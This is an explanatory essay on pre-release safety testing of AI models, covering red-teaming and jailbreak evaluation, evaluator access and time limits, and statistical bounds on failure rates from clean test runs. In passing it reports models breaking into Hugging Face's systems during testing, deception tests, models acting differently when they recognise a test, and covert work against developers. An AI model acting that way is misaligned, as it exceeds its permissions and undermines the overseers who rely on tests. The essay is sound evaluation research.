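# Safety testing of AI systems before release, and the tasks it leaves untested

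## How AI systems are tested before release, and what a guarantee would be

Pre-release testing of an AI system covers every check of its abilities, behaviour or safeguards made before the public can use it. The systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then answer questions, write code or, when connected to tools such as a browser or a command line, work through long jobs on their own as "agents". A company tests a new model for days or weeks, usually lets a few outside groups test it too, and uses the results in deciding whether to release it and with what restrictions. After release, people give the model tasks that no tester tried. How much people can infer about those tasks from a good test result depends on what the testers did and on the kind of conclusion being drawn.

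### What the tests look for

Some safety tests measure whether a model has dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for instance, includes separate assessments of biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (roughly, how far the model can do AI research itself). A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to bring out what the model can do, because a half-hearted test also produces a low score. Testers call this effort "elicitation".

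Other tests look at how a model tends to behave when it has a choice. A model may be able to lie about its work but never do so, and tests of ability can't show whether it will. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and heeds warnings, whether it deceives users during coding work, and what it does in a scenario with a broken search tool.

Testers also try to get past the safeguards, as a determined customer with bad intentions would. These safeguards are the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, the filters that screen inputs and outputs, the monitors, and the controls on user accounts.

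A result about one of these is weak evidence about the others. For example, in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, switched off the models' cyber safeguards to find out what the models could do. They warn that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use.

### The forms a test takes

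The cheapest kind of test is a fixed set of questions with a marking scheme, called a benchmark. Anyone can rerun it on the next model and compare the scores. A fixed set can also include attacks. For example, the GPT-6 Astra card has a "static" evaluation of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards.

In red teaming, people attack the model, often using other models to help, and adapt their approach to its responses. This finds problems that a fixed list of tests misses, but the outcome depends a good deal on who attacked and for how long, so a red-teaming exercise that finds no problems is harder to interpret than a benchmark score.

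Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal in a simulated environment. AISI's network simulation, Zero Energy, imitates a company network that had been through a security design review, and its builders did not deliberately include a way in. The models had to find an attack path and exploit it without help, and both Astra models succeeded. Agent tasks can also test behaviour. In one of OpenAI's, the model works on difficult hacking problems with a honeypot (a planted temptation) within reach, and the testers watch whether the model declines to exploit it.

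### Who runs them

The developer does most of the testing and describes the tests and results in a system card published with the model. Government institutes such as AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test some models. So do independent organisations such as Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deceptive behaviour in models; METR, which concentrates on what agents can do unaided; and SecureBio, which concentrates on biological risk. The GPT-6 Astra card is long (its chapter on dangerous capabilities begins on page 71), and it covers alignment tests by AISI and Apollo Research on pages 41 to 43.

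The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, holds that outside assessments can complement a company's own safety processes but cannot replace them. The company's staff know the system in depth, while outsiders bring independence and specialist knowledge. Developers have an obvious interest in that view, but it is hard to dispute that their staff know more, given how little outsiders usually see. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party testing has consisted of sending requests over an external interface to a checkpoint, one saved version of the model. The paper also notes that lawmakers and regulators have begun to address outside testing. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires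 large developers to describe how they use third parties and to pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes together with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and permission to train the model further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access is full access to the model. Most outsiders work with black-box access. Charnock and colleagues object to relying on it, arguing that sampling alone cannot efficiently cover the enormous space of possible inputs, so results vary with the evaluator's choice of technique.

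### How little time they have

In July 2026 Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers now get days with a model where they used to get weeks. Researchers often share one access point with other testing groups and reach its usage cap before they can finish a large test. Tests are also getting more expensive, since harder tasks take more computing power. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a "hard mode" version of a cybersecurity benchmark, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000 on the exploit market, where rival bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

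Other sources also suggest that outside evaluators get little time. Charnock and Tlaie's paper gives two documented cases, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, where they had about a week (for the later model, AISI and Apollo Research had less). The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, names Apollo Research, METR and CAISI as lacking the time and model access that rigorous testing needs. This evidence is testimony and a couple of cases, not a measured trend. Some groups get more time. SecureBio had 18 days, or 15 weekdays, with GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn of 2026, which is still under the EU figure.

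According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators who have three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones, build the software that lets a model use tools properly, or re-run failed tests. They fall back on public benchmarks and existing prompts, which tend to reveal only the obvious weaknesses. If this is right, the gaps a short test leaves will be mostly in the kinds of task for which nobody had a test ready.

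Timing is a second difficulty. Outside groups have often worked on the final checkpoint shortly before release, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains, and that leaves little time to act on any problems they find. If they start a month earlier, the developer may change the model so much that the version they tested no longer resembles the one customers get. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks the underlying problem is that companies grant access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan told Axios. Various groups have proposed longer testing windows and deeper access. More time would allow more trials, but no amount of time would make the result a guarantee.

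### What a guarantee would be

A guarantee here is a conclusion that, if a set of assumptions *A* holds, no run of the system on any task in a set *T* produces a failure of kind *F*. Unless *A*, *T* and *F* are all stated, it is impossible to say what is guaranteed.

People also use "guarantee" for several weaker claims. Suppose testers run a coding agent 1,000 times on jobs where deleting a user's files would be a mistake, and it never deletes any. They can then say with 95% confidence that the agent makes this mistake in fewer than about 3 in 1,000 jobs drawn in the same way from the same pool. This bound is useful, but the agent could still delete a user's files on its next job. The clean runs also make it somewhat more likely that the agent will avoid similar mistakes outside the pool, such as deleting a customer database, but the test doesn't provide a confidence level for that inference.

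Deciding that a model's risk is acceptable is different from finding that the model is incapable of harm, because the decision also depends on the model's benefits and on who would bear the harm. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 2026, after rating both "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Given those ratings, OpenAI cannot have based the release on a finding that the models were incapable of harm.

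One genuine failure disproves the claim that a system is safe on every task, but passed tests can't prove it unless they cover every possible task, and nobody can test them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10<sup>47</sup> different strings of ten words. Most are gibberish, but real conversations run to thousands of words, and an agent also reads files and web pages that nobody wrote with it in mind. Models also usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that handles a prompt safely once may fail on the same prompt the next time.

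A single failure disproves the claim that an AI system is safe on every task, but it does not disprove the claim that the system is safe on nearly every task. Critics of AI companies sometimes miss this distinction. A tester who finds one bad answer has learned that the failure rate is above zero, and needs many more trials to learn whether it is one in ten or one in a million.

### What a real guarantee looks like

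Some properties of software can be guaranteed through formal verification, which means writing a property in a mathematical language and proving step by step that the program has it, while a separate program checks every step. This used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

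The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes. If nothing crashes, the fuzzer may just not have tried the bad input yet. The proof project replaced this sampling with proofs for 239 of the entry points that fuzzers use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs address whether the program would exit normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion, on inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could not have covered them all. While working on the proofs, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

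The proof has all the parts of the definition: *F* is an abnormal exit, *T* is every input below the size limit at those entry points, and *A* includes the accuracy of the processor and operating-system model. The proof covers one fixed piece of code, so someone has to check it again if the code changes. It also does not establish that the library gives right answers. A decompression routine that returned the wrong file would satisfy the property unless one of the assertions caught the error.

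Proofs vary in how much they assume. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal with about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof. The proof relies on about 26,000 lines whose correctness the checker cannot confirm, which define "secure" and describe how the processor behaves. If those lines are right, the proof rules out every attack that would violate the stated properties, but parts of the system outside the proof can still fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how a programmer fuzzed a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language it is built on. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technique but reports gaining no great confidence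 from hearing that a system has been formally verified, partly because people mean such different things by the phrase.

The specification can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, take an example from a benchmark of AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. The system was given the deliberately false step that if 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51 (the right answer is 45). Its translation declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, so the premise can never hold, and any conclusion follows from it. The false statement therefore became provable, and a checker would accept the proof.

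### Why "safe on any task" has no such specification

A language model is also a program, and it is fixed once its weights are frozen, so in principle somebody could prove theorems about it. The first difficulty is stating the theorem to be proved.

Tolmach and Klaus list what an engineer must settle before proving anything about a queue shared by several processes, such as which property counts, whether memory can run out, and which operations happen in one indivisible step. That list is tedious but finite. Proving that an AI system "behaves safely" would require a rule that sorts every possible transcript into harmful and harmless, and a transcript often lacks the information needed to decide. For example, an administrator and a thief can use the same script for resetting passwords, and whether deleting a folder was a disaster depends on whether there was a backup.

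The set of tasks is also hard to define. A model's maximum input length, like the 64-megabyte limit, restricts how long the text can be but not what situations it can describe. Once an agent has a browser, its next input also depends on the effects of what it has just done. The product changes too, because developers adjust the instructions, filters and tools around the same model.

One could try to get around this by writing a long rulebook and having a second model judge every transcript against it. Even if someone then managed a proof, it would show only that the second model never objects, which is what Tolmach and Klaus call a "valid proof of the wrong property."

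Narrower properties may be provable. "No program in this container can open a connection to an address that is not on this list" is a claim about ordinary software, and it could hold whatever the model inside attempts. Such a proof would be useful. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. Chan, speaking to Axios about the general problem, said it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders. A proof about the box would hold only if its assumptions about the hardware and the people operating it were correct. It also would not cover what the model does through the connections it is allowed to use.

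### Is a guarantee too much to ask?

No test of anything meets this standard. Crash tests do not prove that a car is safe, drug trials miss rare side effects, and even proofs about software rest on assumptions that may be wrong. Requiring a guarantee before release would permanently keep every language model off the market, along with most cars and medicines.

The objection shows that a guarantee is too much to demand, but it does not justify saying "we tested it and it is safe", which claims one. It is more useful to ask which claims a given test supports. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) bases a scheme of outside assessment on this idea, for the risk that a model covertly works against its developers. Under the scheme, evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims that the developer has made.

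Tests can show that an ability exists. One success is enough, so AISI's work on Zero Energy established that GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards off, can break into a simulated company network that has no planted way in. If the marking is sound, tests can also show what a particular checkpoint did on a particular list of prompts, and put an upper limit on how often it would fail on more prompts from the same source. Claims that an ability or a bad habit is absent are much harder to support, and a reassuring system card depends most on those claims.

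Older branches of engineering have an advantage in testing because their theories connect tested cases to untested ones. When engineers load a bridge with forty trucks, mechanics lets them infer something about how it would hold thirty trucks or forty buses. There is no comparable theory for identifying which tasks are less demanding for a language model than those it has already passed.

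## What a clean result proves about the tasks that were sampled

A clean result is a test run in which the testers observed no failures. Fairly simple statistics then give an upper limit on how often the model fails on tasks like the ones sampled, and that limit is often higher than people expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of the tasks in some pool. Testers draw *n* tasks from the pool at random, and the outcome of one trial has no bearing on the next. Each trial has a 1 − *p* chance of going well, so the chance that all of them go well is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

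(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 300 clean trials, the bound is about 1%. This approximation is slightly too high when there are few trials. For 10 trials it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

The usual source for this "rule of three" is a medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983), *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces the rule's first discussion in medical literature to 1975. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of the rule when some were claiming zero deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations.

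The 95% describes how the method performs over many uses. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a test of this size would find no failures less than 5% of the time. That does not mean there is a 95% probability that this model's rate is below the bound. Calculating that probability also requires stating what one believed about the rate before the test.

### Ten days of testing

Suppose an evaluator runs and marks 300 trials a day for ten days and finds no failures in the 3,000 trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.1%. If people use the model ten million times a day on tasks like those in the pool, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures daily. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but this test cannot distinguish those cases from a rate just under the bound. That uncertainty matters much more if the failure is deleting a customer database than if it is formatting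 a spreadsheet badly.

The bound is looser for particular kinds of task. If the 3,000 trials are split evenly over 30 categories, each category gets 100 trials and a bound of about 3%. Each of these bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so one or two errors among the 30 would be unsurprising. The standard fix is to divide the 5% allowance by 30, which gives 95% confidence that all 30 bounds hold but raises each one to about 6%.

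The pooled figure of 0.1% is correct only for someone who uses all 30 categories equally. A model that failed on 3% of tasks in one category and never in the other 29 would have an overall failure rate of exactly 0.1%. A customer who bought it for the failing category would see about one failure in every 33 jobs.

Agents are harder to test this way because each run takes so long, and the problem grows as they take on longer jobs. If a run lasts eight hours and the evaluator can keep 20 going around the clock, ten days allow 600 runs and a bound of 0.5%. If a run lasts five days, the same schedule allows only 40 runs and a bound of about 7%. Spreading those 40 over the 30 categories would leave most categories with a single run, and one clean run gives an upper bound of 95%.

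The steps of a long run share a history, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it, so 40 runs with thousands of steps do not amount to thousands of independent trials. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies agents that work through a series of milestones, a failure-free record bounds the risk of a whole campaign only through a model of the consequences of failures. The paper also derives a certificate by counting segments of a run, under assumptions that include a reset at milestones. An evaluator would have to show that real jobs meet these assumptions.

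Some statisticians think the rule of three is too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several such bounds. Adding up all 30 category bounds, for example, assumes close to the worst in every category at once. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) recommends starting from an explicit estimate based on everything already known and updating it with the test results, because it is "better to be candid than conservative." This is good advice for a surgeon with decades of comparable operations to draw on. For a new AI model, though, the prior information is mostly the record of earlier models, and people disagree about how much that record is worth. The upper bound can be calculated without settling that disagreement.

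### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, approaches the problem by comparing two hypotheses. Under one, the model has an elevated failure rate *p*<sub>u</sub>. Under the other it has an acceptable rate *p*<sub>s</sub>, which in Kaur's main examples is half as high. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is how probable the result would be under the elevated rate, divided by how probable it would be under the acceptable one:

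Λ<sub>0</sub> = [(1 − *p*<sub>u</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>s</sub>)]<sup>*n*</sup>

The odds someone should give to the elevated rate after the test are the odds they gave it before, multiplied by Λ<sub>0</sub>. If Λ<sub>0</sub> is near 1, they have learned almost nothing from the test.

AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful requests. Suppose a model fails on either one in 1,000 such requests or one in 2,000, and a tester considers the two rates equally likely. Passing all 520 is 0.77 times as likely at the worse rate as at the better one, so a clean run should lower the tester's probability for the worse rate from 50% to about 44%. If the two candidate rates are ten times higher (1% and 0.5%), the same clean run should lower it from 50% to about 7%. A clean result is therefore good evidence about common failures, but it becomes poorer evidence as failures get rarer.

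Turned round, the formula shows how many trials a given change of mind requires. To multiply the odds by a factor τ, where the acceptable rate is *r* times the elevated one, testers need roughly

*n* ≈ −ln τ / [*p*<sub>u</sub>(1 − *r*)]

trials. For a tenfold shift with *r* at one half, that is 458 prompts when the elevated rate is 1 in 100, and about 46,000 when it is 1 in 10,000. (How large a shift a release decision needs depends on the costs of being wrong.) Any real budget also has a ceiling, so there is a failure rate below which no affordable benchmark can produce the required shift. With a ceiling of 100,000 independent trials, Kaur puts this boundary at about 1.4 in 100,000 for merely halving the odds. For the ten-day test with its 3,000 trials, the same formula puts it at about 1 in 2,200.

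Kaur does not claim that any specific danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the boundary, because nobody has good measurements of those rates. Whether a category falls below it also depends on how strictly testers mark answers. If they flag borderline responses, they count more events, which can raise a category's rate enough for a benchmark to detect it.

A simpler calculation gives the chance that a model with a known failure rate passes a test without a single failure. Kaur calls this the probability of false certification and calculates it as (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *p* is the failure rate and *n* is the number of trials. The figures in the table below are Kaur's, except those in the column for 3,000 trials, which come from applying the formula to the ten-day test.

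| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 3,000 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 74.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 97.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would get through an AdvBench-sized test with no failures 59.4% of the time. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 items. Suites of this size are adequate for detecting failures that occur around once in 100 prompts, but nearly useless for those that occur once in 10,000. Kaur acknowledges that the failure rates in these calculations are assumptions, and the mathematics is elementary, so the conclusions are hard to dispute, at least where trials are independent.

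Developers often also want to show that the new model fails less often than the old one, which takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, testers need about 3,679 prompts for each model, more than in the whole ten-day test. Kaur estimates that the chance of detecting such a fall was 22.6% for AdvBench and no more than 59.3% for any of the eight suites.

### One failure against a clean run

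Kaur also works out when a clean run carries more evidence than a single observed failure. With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000, one failure multiplies the odds of the worse hypothesis by 1.54, while a clean run multiplies them by 0.77. The failure moves belief further. The two are equally strong at a rate of about

*p*<sup>×</sup> ≈ ln(1/*r*) / [2*n*(1 − *r*)]

which comes to 1.33 in 1,000 for 520 prompts. Above that rate the clean run carries more evidence, and Kaur offers this as a reply to people who think safety benchmarks are close to worthless.

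The reply is correct, but it supports benchmarks less than it seems to. Once the elevated rate exceeds twice the crossing rate, even a single failure in 520 prompts counts in the model's favour, because more failures would be expected under the worse hypothesis (about five if the elevated rate is 1%). A clean run outweighs a failure that points the other way only when the elevated rate is between roughly 1.3 and 2.7 in 1,000.

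As a harm gets rarer, the evidence from a clean run approaches zero, but a single failure still nearly doubles the odds of the worse hypothesis. Kaur calculates that at a rate of 1 in 100,000, one failure carries about 266 times as much evidence as a clean run. A clean run is also almost no evidence that a model is incapable of some dangerous output.

### When the trials are not independent

These formulas assume that each trial brings new information, but people who build benchmarks often write many variations on a modest number of templates. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal adds less information than the first.

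Survey statisticians correct for this with the "design effect", 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose the 3,000 prompts in the ten-day test came from 120 templates with 25 variants each. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample is about 880, so the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%. If the variants of a template always passed or failed together, the effective sample would be 120 and the bound would be 2.5%.

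Kaur warns that this correction is only an approximation. It is better to report the exact bound for the raw count alongside a second bound from a statistical model of the clustering. Positive correlation makes a clean run more likely at any given failure rate, and therefore less informative.

Published results often leave out what readers would need to make the correction. In its 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. On one of the four prompts, about half the responses were harmful. The rate per response is more relevant to users, because they receive individual responses, but readers cannot calculate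 it from the card.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment that drew 100 samples for each combination of prompt and settings. About 5.5% of responses were failures even at temperature zero, the setting that should make a model's choice of words least random. The paper concludes that taking only one to three samples per prompt systematically understates the risk.

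Sampling one response to each of many prompts gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate per response, and is usually the best way to estimate it on a fixed budget. But it understates what a persistent user can achieve. If a prompt produces a failure 5.5% of the time, someone who sends it 20 times has about a two-in-three chance of at least one failure.

### Why a skilled attack needs fewer trials

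A benchmark needs thousands of prompts because each one has so little chance of exposing the problem, but a good red team can provide as much evidence in a single campaign. Suppose a campaign breaks through 90% of the time when a model is unsafe in the relevant way and 10% of the time when its risk is acceptable. The campaign is then one-ninth as likely to fail against an unsafe model as against an acceptable one, so if it fails, someone who saw a 50% chance that the model was unsafe should lower that to 10%. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed benchmark aimed at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would need about 4,400 clean prompts to justify the same drop.

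How much evidence a failed campaign provides depends on the gap between the two success rates, which Kaur calls discrimination. A campaign might succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, perhaps because its marking scheme counts harmless chemistry as dangerous. Five failed campaigns of this sort provide less evidence than one that discriminates well. Companies and researchers commonly report attack success rates, but a success rate alone doesn't show which sort of campaign was run.

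This argument is easy to misuse by counting each message as a separate trial, which would make a week's work by one team look like a large sample. A red-teamer who sends 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, has completed one trial, because the messages all belong to a single line of attack. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared notes.

The team also has to estimate the two success rates. For the rate against unsafe models, Kaur recommends a positive control, in which the team runs the same procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability and counts how often the procedure succeeds. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost none report this rate, without which readers cannot judge how much evidence a campaign that found nothing provides. The rate against acceptable models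 is harder to estimate. Kaur's 90% and 10% are illustrations, and no published procedure has been shown to reach them.

Calibrating the procedure takes trials too. If a team broke the reference model in nine campaigns out of ten, the true success rate could, at 95% confidence, be as low as about 61%. If the success rate against acceptable models is 10%, one failed campaign would then cut the odds that the target is unacceptable by a little over half, rather than by a factor of nine. The reference model also has to resemble the target, and it will be a poor guide if the target behaves differently when it recognises a test.

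A tester's skill can therefore replace a large sample, provided someone has measured it. The result is evidence about whether the model has a particular weakness that this kind of attack would find. It does not measure how often ordinary users will run into trouble.

### Failures too rare to test for

For some failures, even one is too many. If people use a model ten million times a day and its developer wants no more than one catastrophe in 100 days, the failure rate can be no higher than about one in a billion uses. Showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion trials without a failure, or about 27,000 years of testing at 300 trials a day.

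This problem arose in aviation decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion on a ten-hour mission. At that limit, the system runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails. Testers would wait more than a million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They also considered other kinds of evidence, including good engineering practice and the record of bugs found and fixed. Combining the evidence supported stronger claims, but these still fell short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude.

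Some engineers hoped to build an extremely reliable system out of several moderately reliable ones. If three separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, then two of them will almost never fail together. But Butler and Finelli point out that nobody can confirm this independence by testing. If simultaneous failures occurred once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often than the simple calculation suggests, engineers could test for 100 years and would most likely not see one. Knight and Leveson had already given reason to doubt independence when they ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently.

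Multiplying failure rates in the same way can understate the risk for AI safeguards, because an attack written in code or in a rare language might well get past both the model and a separate filter. If the model wrongly complies with one harmful request in 1,000, and the filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000, multiplying gives one in a million. The ten-day test could roughly check either of the first two figures, but not the product.

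Some of the older pessimism is out of date. Butler and Finelli noted that very high reliability can be measured if a system receives inputs slowly in use but can be run quickly in testing, and a language model is easier to copy than an aircraft computer. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on*, agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They add that other doubts then matter most, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and the marking is correct. In a run of three billion trials, a marker that raised a false alarm once in a million trials would produce 3,000 false alarms for people to sort through. If the marker missed half the real failures, the true upper bound on the failure rate would be twice the calculated one.

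Littlewood and Strigini say their 1993 paper did not set a fixed limit on the reliability that testing can show, though other authors often cite it for one, usually a failure probability of one in 10,000 or 100,000. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone can pay for.

### Forecasting from near misses

A pass-or-fail score doesn't record how likely a prompt is to produce a harmful answer. If one prompt produces a harmful answer once in 50 attempts and another once in a billion, both will probably pass a test that tries each prompt once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures that didn't appear in the test.

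For each test query *x*, the researchers estimate an "elicitation probability" *p*(*x*), the chance that a response to that query shows the bad behaviour. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the very small probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for floods and other record events, suggests that for many distributions, the logarithm of the fraction of queries scoring above ψ falls in a straight line as ψ rises through the highest scores. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. From 1,000 queries, for example, they can forecast the highest elicitation probability among 100,000.

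To check the method, the researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 of the queries and compared each forecast with the models' actual behavior on 10,000 to 90,000 others.

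The extreme-value method's forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method, and underestimates are the dangerous errors. The extreme-value method did better at forecasting what share of queries would exceed a given danger level when almost none had done so in the test. Those forecasts were off by six- or sevenfold on average, while the bell curve's were off by a factor of 2,000 or more.

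In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. This shortcut takes a single pass through the model but ignores every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 real responses to each of 10,000 queries and looked for telltale keywords, and the forecasts were still accurate. In a further experiment without any attackers, they varied the instructions that set up an assistant for different jobs and measured how often it chose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were accurate there too, although Jones and colleagues caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended use.

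The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, so it does not cover attackers who adapt to the model or customers who find new uses for it. It also assumes that the ten highest scores are far enough into the tail for the straight line to apply, and a forecast based on ten points is sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test. The researchers checked only deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. They expect the line to extend further but have not shown that it does.

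In the ten-day example, one day's use is more than 3,000 times the size of the whole test, and a year's use is more than a million times. An outside evaluator may not have the probabilities the model assigns to words, which the shortcut requires, and would then have to estimate the elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling. At 100 responses per query, 3,000 trials would cover 30 queries.

Several groups have since tried to make these estimates with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, drawing responses from a version of the model steered towards harmful output and then correcting the count for the steering. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) addresses a case in which 2,000 runs per model typically turned up no failures. The runs showed that failures were rare both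 before and after additional training on secure code, but not whether the training had helped. The paper proposes amplifying the failure until it is common enough to measure, then working back to the original rate.

When marking is automatic, evaluators can still run enough tests to measure very low failure rates. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports failure rates on school-style mathematics problems at an evaluation size of one million. On one problem template, two models that looked nearly perfect had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. Where a model made no errors, the upper bound on its failure rate was about 5 in a million. Checking a million agent runs for subtle sabotage would require a marker that evaluators could trust about as much as they trust a computer to check sums.

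## Whether safety on tested tasks carries over to untested ones

The bounds in the ten-day example apply only to tasks from the pool the testers drew on. People who cite a good test result usually want it to cover more than that, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The model behaved safely on the tasks in the test.
2. The untested tasks resemble the tested ones in whatever determines whether the model fails.
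3. So the model will behave safely on the untested tasks too.

Testing can support the claim that a model is safe on the tested tasks, within the limits set by sample size. The claim that untested tasks are similar enough for that safety to carry over needs separate evidence, which is easy to leave out. Judging this similarity by the wording of requests can be misleading. A request for a poison recipe is worded differently in Portuguese and English, but a safe model refuses both. Two requests to "clear out the old accounts" can have identical wording even though one concerns a practice database and the other a bank's live database.

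### Why a clean result alone puts no limit on failures in use

Kaur gives a short argument that the second premise is necessary. Let *Q* be the distribution of tasks in the test and *P* the distribution of tasks in real use. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the model fails on task *x* and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate in the test is E<sub>*Q*</sub>[*h*], the average of *h* over tasks drawn from *Q*, and the failure rate in use is E<sub>*P*</sub>[*h*]. Running *n* trials without a failure puts an upper bound on E<sub>*Q*</sub>[*h*] but not on E<sub>*P*</sub>[*h*], because the failures could all be on tasks that are very rare under *Q* and very common under *P*.

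Suppose a model fails every task of one kind, which makes up one in 100,000 tasks in the test pool but one in five in real use. A test of 3,000 trials would have a 97% chance of missing the problem, even though the model would fail a fifth of the tasks people give it. People would notice a gap that large within hours of release, but smaller gaps can arise in the same way and take months to notice.

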